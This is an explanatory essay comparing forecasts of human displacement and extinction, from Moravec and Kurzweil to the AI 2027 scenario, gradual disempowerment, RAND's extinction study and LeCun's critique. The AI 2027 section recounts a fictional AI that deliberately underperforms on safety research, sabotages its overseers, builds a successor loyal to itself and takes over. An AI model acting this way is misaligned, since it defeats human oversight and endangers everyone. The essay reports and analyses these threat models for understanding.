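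Lovelock, best known for the theory that living things help keep the Earth habitable, made a gentler prediction in *Novacene* (2019). HotHardware's *Scientist Argues Cyborgs Will Eventually Replace Humans As Rulers Of The World* explains that by "cyborgs" he meant advanced robots and AI systems, which he didn't expect to merge with people or turn against them. In passages that Slashdot quotes, he dates the start of the new era to the point when people needed computers to design computers, and suggests that a new form of life might emerge from something like AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system. The cyborgs would stay dominant, with humans as something like their houseplants, and both would want to protect the Earth from climate change. Because Lovelock thought the era had already started, his prediction has no deadline to test it against, and his evidence, an AI system's mastery of board games,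 falls far short of showing that AI could run a planet.

Harari gave the longest range. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2018, he said that people alive today are probably among the last generations of *Homo sapiens*, and that "within a century or two" beings more different from us than we are from Neanderthals will dominate the Earth. He predicted that humans would be both transformed and displaced through the engineering of bodies, brains and minds. The biologist Lee Silver had already described a slower, purely genetic split. Harari reasoned from the direction of biotechnology and computing and did not calculate a rate, so "a century or two" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Read literally, it means 2118 to 2218, and he gave no earlier milestone for testing it.

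### What Rees gave even odds to

Rees is the only one of the eight whose best-known forecast is a probability. It concerns the survival of civilisation, which could collapse and leave hundreds of millions of people alive, but summaries often make it about human extinction. *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) quotes Rees as giving "our present civilisation" no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. A blurb for *Our Final Century* at the bookseller QBD says instead that "our species" has only a 50/50 chance of surviving the century.

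The book's packaging encouraged the stronger reading, with a subtitle that referred to a 50/50 threat to "humanity's survival". In CSER's *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees recalls that his title ended in a question mark, which the British publisher deleted, and that the American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. He also says there that "scientists are rotten forecasters".

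Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving to 2100 at no more than one half, but his figure doesn't give the chance of extinction. If the odds for civilisation were exactly even, and one collapse in twenty killed everybody, the chance of extinction by this route would be 2.5% by 2100. Rees reached his figure by judgement, after considering engineered viruses, nanotechnology, environmental damage and the growing power of small groups to do harm. Tickell thought it too gloomy and had "greater faith in human ingenuity".

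The years since 2003 have barely tested this prediction. At a constant risk, a 50% chance of civilisation lasting from 2003 to 2100 would mean a danger of about 0.7% a year, and so an 85% chance of reaching 2026.

The table lists the main predictions in order of the year each author made them.

| Person | Year of statement | Event | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Machines as complex as people, then displacement | Machines within a century; no year for displacement | Retina scaled up by neuron count; price of computing |
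| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, with displacement soon after | 2005–2030 | Hardware trend, then analogy |
| Warwick | 1995–1998 | Displacement | 2050 in a worst-case scenario; possibly by 2100; no year in his 1997 article | Argument that the more intelligent side dominates |
| Moravec | 1998–1999 | Human-level robots, which then surpass people | 2040, then 2050 | Retina scaled up by size; price of computing |
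| Kurzweil | 1999 | No clear line between humans and computers | 2099 | Growth of computing power |
| Rees | 2003 | End of present civilisation | At least 50% by 2100 | Judgement |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, then merger | 2029, then 2045 | Growth of computing power |
| Altman | 2017 | Merger, or humans surpassed | 2025–2075 | Other people's guesses |
| Harari | 2018 | Transformation and displacement | "A century or two" | Direction of biotechnology and computing |
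| Lovelock | 2019 | Displacement | Era already begun | Computers' role in designing computers; AlphaZero |

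## Why do some forecasters expect the end of humans within decades?

Moravec and Kurzweil took their dates from the price of computing. The people who now give the earliest dates rely mostly on a feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress speeds up as humans drop out of the work. Their argument has five links:

1. AI systems automate AI research, starting with the programming.
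2. The faster research produces superintelligence.
3. The superintelligence has goals that conflict with human interests, because its developers failed to give it the goals they meant to.
4. Humans lose the ability to overrule it or switch it off.
5. Humans die, either because the system kills them or because its factories crowd them out.

The first four links lead to displacement, and extinction comes only with the fifth. For extinction to come early, each link has to follow quickly from the one before. If any of them takes thirty years, extinction is at least thirty years away.

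### A scenario with a date for every link

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives a date for each step, using a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The story has two endings, and in the worse one events happen as follows.

| Event | Date in the story | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coders, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | – |
| AI does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 5 months |
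| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 4 months |
| Humans lose their last plausible chance of control | End of December 2027 | Under a month |
| AI kills everyone | Mid-2030 | About 2.5 years |

The table has no row for the conflict of goals because it takes no extra time. The conflict arises while OpenBrain trains a system called Agent-4, mostly to succeed at hard tasks. The company also trains it to be honest, but outside a few subjects where answers can be checked, the training doesn't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up driven to do research and gain influence, but not to look after people.

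In the scenario "AI 2027", researchers find evidence in September 2027 that an AI system called Agent-4 has been sabotaging their work. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, which suggests that the unaltered system has been underperforming on purpose. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself.

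The last gap is the longest because the AI needs people until it has robots and factories. It gets these by persuading the American and Chinese governments to let AI systems run a military build-up. The two countries' systems later merge under a sham peace deal. In mid-2030 the merged system releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors. The system keeps scans of the victims' brains and some bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". Corgis and wolves can interbreed, so if the comparison is taken literally, Mayr's rule might not count the species as extinct, but the scenario is clearly meant to end with humans gone.

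When the project published the scenario, 2027 was its most likely year for AGI. Its medians were later, and mid-2030 was never a median date for extinction. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid phase moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Another co-author, the forecaster Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the first milestone in the table.

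Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague claims are more likely to come true than detailed ones, but that working through a specific story is useful even if it is unlikely. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then, AI has automated OpenBrain's coding, but none of the other events in the table has happened.

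### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts three times since December 2025, first towards later dates and then back towards earlier ones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Newspapers reported this revision as a delay to the destruction of humanity. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, and adds that the forecast contains no guess about when AI might destroy humanity.

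Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

Both relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities. METR's "time horizon" is the length of coding task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. New models had kept to a fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling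 time, the second change alone accounts for about six months of the year and a half he took off his forecast.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again, and estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Some of the team had been assuming this already, and others hadn't thought much about it. The medians would therefore be too early if development were deliberately slowed.

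### Is AI research speeding itself up?

For its August forecast the project gave most weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so its simplest model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this extra speed doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coding = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

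Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 today and needs to reach about 20, and that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table gives the formula's results for other estimates, counting from August 2026.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the extra speed | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|
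| 4 (survey of Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 (METR study, upper figure) | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 (METR study, lower figure) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.04 | 10 months | Early 2034 |

METR's figures are the best evidence against a large speed-up so far. METR thinks they are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. But even the lowest figure puts automation only two years later than Kokotajlo's figure does. As with Moravec's estimates of the brain, a big error about the level changes the date only slightly as long as growth continues.

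The growth rate has weaker support. It comes largely from two surveys of Anthropic's employees, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in the first and 4 in the second, seven months later. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The project concedes that employees probably overrate the help they get, but argues that a steady bias would not produce three doublings in under a year. That is a fair reply about bias, but two surveys are limited evidence of a trend.

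The project's forecasters found it encouraging that extrapolating uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own figures for the full one.

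Automated coding is also only part of automated research. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. The newest evidence suggests that taste may not limit progress for long. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the project cites, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks that have checkable answers. Choosing a direction for a field rarely has a checkable answer, so the results don't show whether AI can match experts at that harder task.

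The limited supply of computers is a harder obstacle to overcome between automated research and superintelligence. Ideas for better algorithms have to be tested, and adding AI researchers doesn't increase the number of chips available for testing. By September 2027 in the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times. The project's August model also accounts for the time it takes to train a new system before anyone benefits from a better algorithm, and this made very fast progress after automation less likely.

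Faster research doesn't change the limits of what software can do, either. *AI 2027* itself calculates that if human researchers would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI systems working 100 times faster would run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days. So the feedback loop leads to superintelligence only if superintelligence is possible within those limits, and trends in coding speed can't show whether it is.

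Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* reports that when an interviewer pointed to the shortcomings of today's AI systems, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined horses looking at an early car and listing all the things it couldn't do yet. The analogy is a good reason not to treat present weaknesses as permanent. It doesn't help with dates, because those depend on how fast the technology is improving.

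### Goals, control and survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it would not have the goals its makers intended. Developers train neural networks instead of designing them part by part, so engineers can't inspect a network's plans, and the goals given in training may stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) attributes this argument to his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

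Critics reply that nobody has shown any of this for a superintelligent system, because none exists. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* names two unproven assumptions behind such scenarios, that AI will eventually outwit humans and that its goals will conflict with theirs. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence for the second, because OpenAI's agents were still pursuing an assigned task rather than lasting goals of their own. The scenario in *AI 2027* also depends on AI systems no longer reasoning in readable English. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the systems that automate research still reason in readable English, people will spot bad goals much more easily and the scenario becomes more hopeful.

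AI companies don't claim to have solved alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals to match what people intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The lack of a plan matters more if there is little time left to make one. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 should therefore think it more likely to have bad goals than someone who expects it in 2060 and thinks the extra decades will go into research.

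Humans would lose control of an AI system only if they failed to stop it despite some warning. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that an AI threat to the whole species would develop over a long period, giving humanity time to respond. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people get a warning but carry on because they fear losing a race. In its better ending, which branches off at the same point, the United States brings in outside oversight and humans stay in control. Which ending happens depends on a vote that could have gone either way.

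The project has since described its preferred way of slowing down, Plan A, which would pause AI in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human experts. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, report that its authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

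The step from lost control to extinction has drawn a different objection. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) accepts the scenario's premise of rapidly advancing technology but objects that only the attacker gets to use it. A world that can build a dozen silent plagues might also have far better ways of detecting and stopping them, and killing everyone would be difficult anyway. The scenario implies that the attacker controls the defenders' AI systems by then, so the fifth link depends heavily on the fourth. If people have even one capable AI system that is really on their side, the attack might fail.

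Slow growth in physical industry could also delay extinction, even if humans lost control just as early. Alexander writes that a hostile AI could move against humans "as early as 2030", once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In the scenario, the robot economy could double about once a year. If that economy took twenty years to become self-sufficient instead of two and a half, humans would still lose control at the end of 2027, but the AI would have reason to keep them alive until the late 2040s.

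### Multiplying the links

To see what the chain implies for the next ten years, suppose a forecaster gives these chances, each assuming that the earlier links have already held:

- AI automates AI research: 60%
- superintelligence follows in time: 60%
- its goals conflict with human interests: 50%
- humans lose control: 60%
- everyone dies before the ten years are up: 50%

Multiplying the first four probabilities gives an 11% chance of displacement, and including the fifth gives a 5% chance of extinction. These illustrative inputs show how someone can consider every link about as likely as not and still think extinction within ten years improbable.

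For a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the five links need an average probability of 87%, and for a 10% chance they need an average of 63%. Two people whose answers differ fivefold may therefore be only 24 percentage points apart on each link.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links can give a figure that is too low or too high. Treating the links as independent makes it too low, because they tend to be true together. Very fast research, for example, makes bad goals more likely and makes it harder for people to react. The chain also leaves out other ways AI could end humanity, such as a person using it to build a weapon. But the figure may be too high if a forecaster gives each link 90% because it sounds plausible in a well-told story.

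### What Soares, Hinton and Coxon have claimed

Soares gives the highest figure of the three. Asked on a 2026 podcast whether humans might be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point" (quoted in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*). That implies a median extinction date before the end of 2036. His figure depends on two beliefs. He says in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. He also expects somebody to build it soon. If he thinks extinction is 90% likely once such AI is built, for example, he must see at least a 56% chance that it will be built in time to kill everyone within the decade. Someone who shared his view of the danger but expected slower progress could give a far lower figure.

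Soares thinks extinction can be avoided, and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. He stopped paying into his retirement account about a decade ago, which is good evidence that he believes his own forecast but has no bearing on whether it is right.

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. In September 2026, a BBC interviewer asked him about a claim that the risk within a decade was above 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he replied that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", that 1% would be "very foolish", and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible figure.

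The new figure, 10% in ten years, is higher than the old one despite looking lower, because at a constant yearly risk it amounts to 27% in thirty years. Hinton also said in the interview that his window for such a disaster had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20 and was now perhaps ten or less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) reports this, citing Business Insider. But Hinton was agreeing that someone else's figure was reasonable, which is weaker than offering one unprompted, and he has called his earlier estimate a gut feeling.

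The interviewer put Hubinger's figure to him, although several outlets credited it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic the day before. Coxon gave no probability. In the thread announcing his departure, which LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what his colleagues think possible, and someone who gives it a 2% chance could agree. He is well placed to report this, having worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hubinger publicly confirmed that he shares the fear, but his own timeframe is ten years, which extends well past 2030.

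Coxon was more specific about control in later interviews, collected in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also said that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at the level required. His warning therefore rests on the first two links of the chain, with very little time between them.

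### Losing influence without a takeover

Some researchers think humans could lose control of their future without a hostile superintelligence or a sudden machine takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human needs partly because they can't function without people taking part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can refuse to take part, so institutions have to give them something in return.

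If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, the institutions keep running while that leverage disappears. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. People may keep the vote, but AI systems will increasingly write the news and draft the laws. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because economic power influences politics and culture, which set the rules for the economy. Competition is enough to cause this even if no AI system is trying to displace humans, because a company or country that insists on keeping slower humans in charge falls behind one that doesn't.

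Humans as a group might lose control even if every AI system faithfully served a human owner who could order it to protect human interests. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests why this could happen. An obedient system helps its owner compete, and competition pushes owners to hand over decisions. An owner who sees the danger can't remove it alone. A binding agreement among the main governments and companies could, and while people still hold real power they have both the means and a motive to make one. How likely they are to do so depends on politics, not only on progress in AI.

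This route doesn't require the second or third link of the chain, since AI only has to be good and cheap enough to replace people in most roles. It is slower because businesses, armies and courts take time to reorganise. It also needn't end in extinction. People without influence might live comfortably for centuries, or they might gradually lose land, energy and food to an economy that no longer depends on them.

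*AI 2027* describes a faster version of the same process. By 2029 in its worse ending, leaders and managers go through the motions of jobs that AI systems really do, and nearly everyone else lives on a generous public income. Even if the killing in 2030 had never happened, forecasters could still argue about when displacement took place. *AI 2027* dates it to December 2027, when humans lose their last plausible chance to control AI, but the people in the story notice only a booming economy and very good new apps that month.

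## Why do others expect it centuries from now, or not at all?

People who expect the end of humans centuries from now, or never, usually doubt one of the five links behind the early forecasts. Some expect capable machines to gain real power only slowly. Others doubt that machines could kill everyone, or that today's methods will ever produce a human-level system. A separate limit applies to forecasts that humans will turn into a new species, because inherited changes can spread only as fast as people have children.

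### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades", as electricity did. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They mean that AI will spread in the way earlier general-purpose technologies spread, which takes four stages:

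1. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT.
2. Companies turn the method into products that work reliably.
3. People try the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organisations change how they work and, where necessary, governments change the law.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and progress at the first doesn't remove the limits at the others. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because developers had to let them learn on real roads without killing people. Electric motors changed factories only after owners had reorganised the work around them. Sometimes the last stage hardly happens. American air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

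Supporters of the opposite view point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) replies that these were curious people trying a free app, and that the next 100 million took about another year. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

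To indicate how much delay this implies, the table shows how long AI would take to account for half of all working hours if its share kept doubling at a steady rate.

| Share doubles every | Starting from 3.5% | Starting from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 7 years |
| 3 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| 10 years | 38 years | 66 years |

These times are probably a little short, since growth tends to slow as a technology approaches saturation. The starting figures are also out of date, because they predate the widespread use of coding agents. But even the slowest case takes less than a century. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that machines will displace humans in 2027, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a forecast of 2450.

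Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on people staying in control of AI. They regard AI as a tool and think people can control it without first solving alignment. In the guide, they say that controlling it this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, AI could eventually do most of the world's work while humans stayed in charge. They don't claim to know how long that would last. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

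The best reply is that AI might remove the obstacles to its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the main argument for rapid spread. An office has to reorganise around an ordinary product, but a system as able as a good employee could learn the office's habits and fit in. Past technologies couldn't do that, so their history may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

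Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the technology. Even with a more capable system, drug trials take time and parliaments have to vote. This is convincing for hospitals and courts, but less so for AI companies, which can use a new system as soon as they finish it and need no regulator's approval to let it write their code. The first link of the chain, the automation of AI research, therefore faces the weakest limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that already write whole files, and treats full self-improvement, in which systems build their own successors, as a further step that might make losing control more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it.

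Slow adoption also gives little protection against an attack. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was changing the job market slowly, but he was much more worried about its use in cyberattacks and biological attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for safety depends instead on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do. They note that security teams coped with earlier "superhuman" tools for finding software flaws because defenders had the tools too and knew their own systems better. They still expect the change to be rough, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

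So the two halves of their position support different conclusions. Evidence about working hours helps in estimating how soon people might gradually lose influence as AI takes over their jobs, but it is of little use for judging whether a hostile system, or a person using one, could suddenly do enormous damage.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

Even a very damaging attack would probably leave survivors. In 2025 three RAND researchers studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team examined how much worse an AI system could make three dangers often called existential: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

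The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to the species, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They concluded that nuclear war fitted this hypothesis, since even a war using every existing warhead would probably leave enough people to rebuild the population. They couldn't rule out extinction in the other two cases, though they thought it would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident.

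Human extinction is hard to cause largely because there are so many people. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than that, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in two million, including people who had foreseen the danger and isolated themselves.

Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it did four things: adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the physical systems involved, won people's help while concealing its purpose, and kept operating after the society that maintained it had collapsed. Present systems appear to fall well short of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose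 control, although some agents have recently acted in ways that resemble the feared behaviour.

The RAND study leaves open the possibility that AI could kill everyone, and its conclusion is weaker than the hypothesis it started with. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it, and that somebody might unintentionally build a system with all four abilities. The study gives no probability or date.

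The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the researchers should have studied how an AI might take control rather than how it might cause extinction. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in order to take over. The Netherlands, which had nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could then bring about extinction slowly, by any means available.

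This is the strongest point against the study, although the Dutch example fits less well than it seems to. The Netherlands had already been losing to an invading army, and the occupation ended five years later because other countries defeated Germany. The example is evidence that a takeover can require very little killing, but not of how long control would last. If an AI system controlled the whole world, no other country would be left to end the occupation.

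The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods humans already know about. A reader commenting on the post reasonably asked for a concrete example, since critics can't check an argument that relies on methods nobody can describe. But a list of known methods doesn't rule out others.

The two sides disagree less about dates than they seem to. *AI 2027* allows only two and a half years between humans losing control and everyone dying. Vermeer's RAND study gives reason to think that gap would be much longer, and that extinction might never follow, but it gives no reason to change the date when humans lose control. Someone could accept the whole study and still expect machines to be in charge by 2035.

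### LeCun's doubts about present methods

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks and left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, thinks the AI industry is on the wrong path. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, and he called this "complete BS". In January he had warned in The New York Times that companies were heading for a dead end, according to a summary by NYU (2026).

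LeCun argues that an LLM learns mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a person or an animal knows about the world. He wants systems with a "world model", which predicts how the system's actions would change a situation. Such a system could compare the predicted results of several actions and pick the best one. To learn to make these predictions, it would need to train on video, sound and sensor readings, which are much noisier than text.

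As evidence, LeCun points to the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. He thinks they don't exist because LLMs can't handle the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports him saying that LLMs pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" with signals from cameras and industrial sensors. "Completely useless" is an exaggeration, because current models can describe pictures and video, but he is right that such robots and cars don't exist yet.

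This objection is weaker against the start of the early forecasts, because they begin with programming. AI research takes place almost entirely in text and code, and LeCun agrees that LLMs can write code. If LLM-based systems can automate that research, they might discover the better method he is looking for, even if they could never fold a shirt. His objection is stronger against the last step. A hostile system that needs factories and robots before it can do without people would have to wait for machines that can cope with the physical world.

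LeCun's rejection of LLMs as the route to human-level AI doesn't imply a distant date either, because it leaves open how soon another approach might work. He is pursuing one, and AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to do so. If his approach worked within ten years, human-level AI would arrive about when many LLM enthusiasts expect it. If it failed too, the wait could be far longer.

LeCun also disagrees with the early forecasters about what goals such machines would have. He has argued for years that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and doesn't come automatically with intelligence. In a talk partly transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", in contrast to LLMs, which developers try to make safe by further training.

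That reassurance depends on his being right that LLMs won't reach human level. He says himself that they aren't safe by design, and nothing in his proposal would make one safe if it did reach that level. A safer system from AMI Labs wouldn't oblige other companies to stop using their own. People could also lose power to machines that don't seek it, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

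### Thirteen generations to 2350

The genetic route is slow because the changes build up over generations. Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, described the classic version of this scenario in his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*. In it, wealthy parents begin by choosing among embryos and later add genes for health, talent and intelligence. Their children inherit these additions and buy more for their own children. Society eventually divides into the "GenRich", who carry the added genes, and the "Naturals", who don't.

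Summaries of Silver's forecast tend to give only its final stage. GM Watch's *The biotechnology culture clash* (2006), from a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, says that he predicted two species of humans. He did, but the scene he set in 2350 shows two social classes that live apart and seldom intermarry, and he expected them to become separate species only later. Anyone who gives 2350 as the date of the species split therefore puts it earlier than Silver did.

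By 2026 even the early steps were incomplete. Clinics can test embryos and let parents choose among them, but this adds no new genes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from embryos whose genes he had edited, and scientists and governments around the world condemned him. Many countries ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *From Remaking Eden to CRISPR* (2026), a blog post that checks Silver's predictions, concludes that social and legal barriers have slowed the move from selecting genes to changing them and that the GenRich and the Naturals have not appeared. This hardly counts against Silver, because less than a tenth of the time between his book and 2350 has passed.

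The number of generations is a more serious problem. The 324 years from 2026 to 2350 span about 13 generations of 25 years each, and natural separation into species usually takes far longer. Neanderthals and modern humans could still have fertile children together when they met, after their ancestors had lived apart for at least 400,000 years, or about 16,000 generations.

Marriage between the classes would also keep pulling them back together. Suppose the enhanced class already exists, and that one in ten of its children has an unaltered parent. Half of such a child's genes come from that parent, so 5% of the class's genes come from outside in each generation. After 13 generations, the share of its ancestry that comes from outside is:

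1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%

If only one child in a hundred has an unaltered parent, the figure is still about 6%. Clinics could preserve the class's advantages by putting the expensive genes back into the children of mixed couples. But these couples would still be having children together, so under Mayr's rule both partners would belong to the same species.

Engineers, however, don't have to wait for differences to build up by chance. They could make hundreds of changes in a single generation, and some might prevent interbreeding, by accident or on purpose. They could, for example, carry the new genes on an extra pair of chromosomes. Horses have 64 chromosomes and donkeys have 62, which is part of the reason mules are infertile. If people with 48 chromosomes had children with people who have the usual 46, those children might have similar fertility problems. This isn't certain, because Przewalski's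 horse has 66 chromosomes and its foals with domestic horses are fertile. Still, engineering answers the comparison with Neanderthals quite well, because it could split the species within thirteen generations, which is too few for a split to happen by chance.

Engineering can't shorten a human life in the same way. If every baby born from 2050 onwards carried altered genes, some people born in 2049 would still be alive around 2150. A superintelligence might design the changes in an afternoon, but the children would still take the usual time to grow up, and the unaltered people would still live out their lives. Altering living adults with implants would be quicker, but their children wouldn't inherit the implants. Forecasters who expect the whole species to be transformed before about 2100 must therefore either assume that something kills the unaltered people or define species by something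 other than inheritance.

### Late and never

A forecaster who says "in 500 years" thinks the danger is real but slow, while one who says "never" thinks something will permanently prevent it.

Slow adoption alone supports a forecast of "late" rather than "never", since AI that takes 66 years to reach half of all working hours still reaches that level. To say "never", a forecaster needs a lasting barrier, such as people always keeping the ability to overrule machines, and has to explain why it would hold for thousands of years as well as for the next fifty. LeCun's criticism of LLMs supports "late" at most, whereas his hope for machines that are safe by design would support "never" if it came true everywhere. Thirteen generations may delay a genetic split without preventing it. The transformation of the whole species might never happen, because one lasting community that refused enhancement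 would be enough to prevent it.

Different evidence would also change the two answers. If AI's share of working hours began to double every year, someone who gave a late date because they expected slow adoption should bring it forward by decades. Someone who says "never" because they expect people to stay in control could keep that view until people tried and failed to switch off an important system.

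A forecaster can also expect humans to be displaced soon but never to go extinct, because a small unaltered population would keep *Homo sapiens* in existence, whoever was in charge. Such a population could even recover from a disaster. With enough land and food, four thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would pass ten million in about 790 years.

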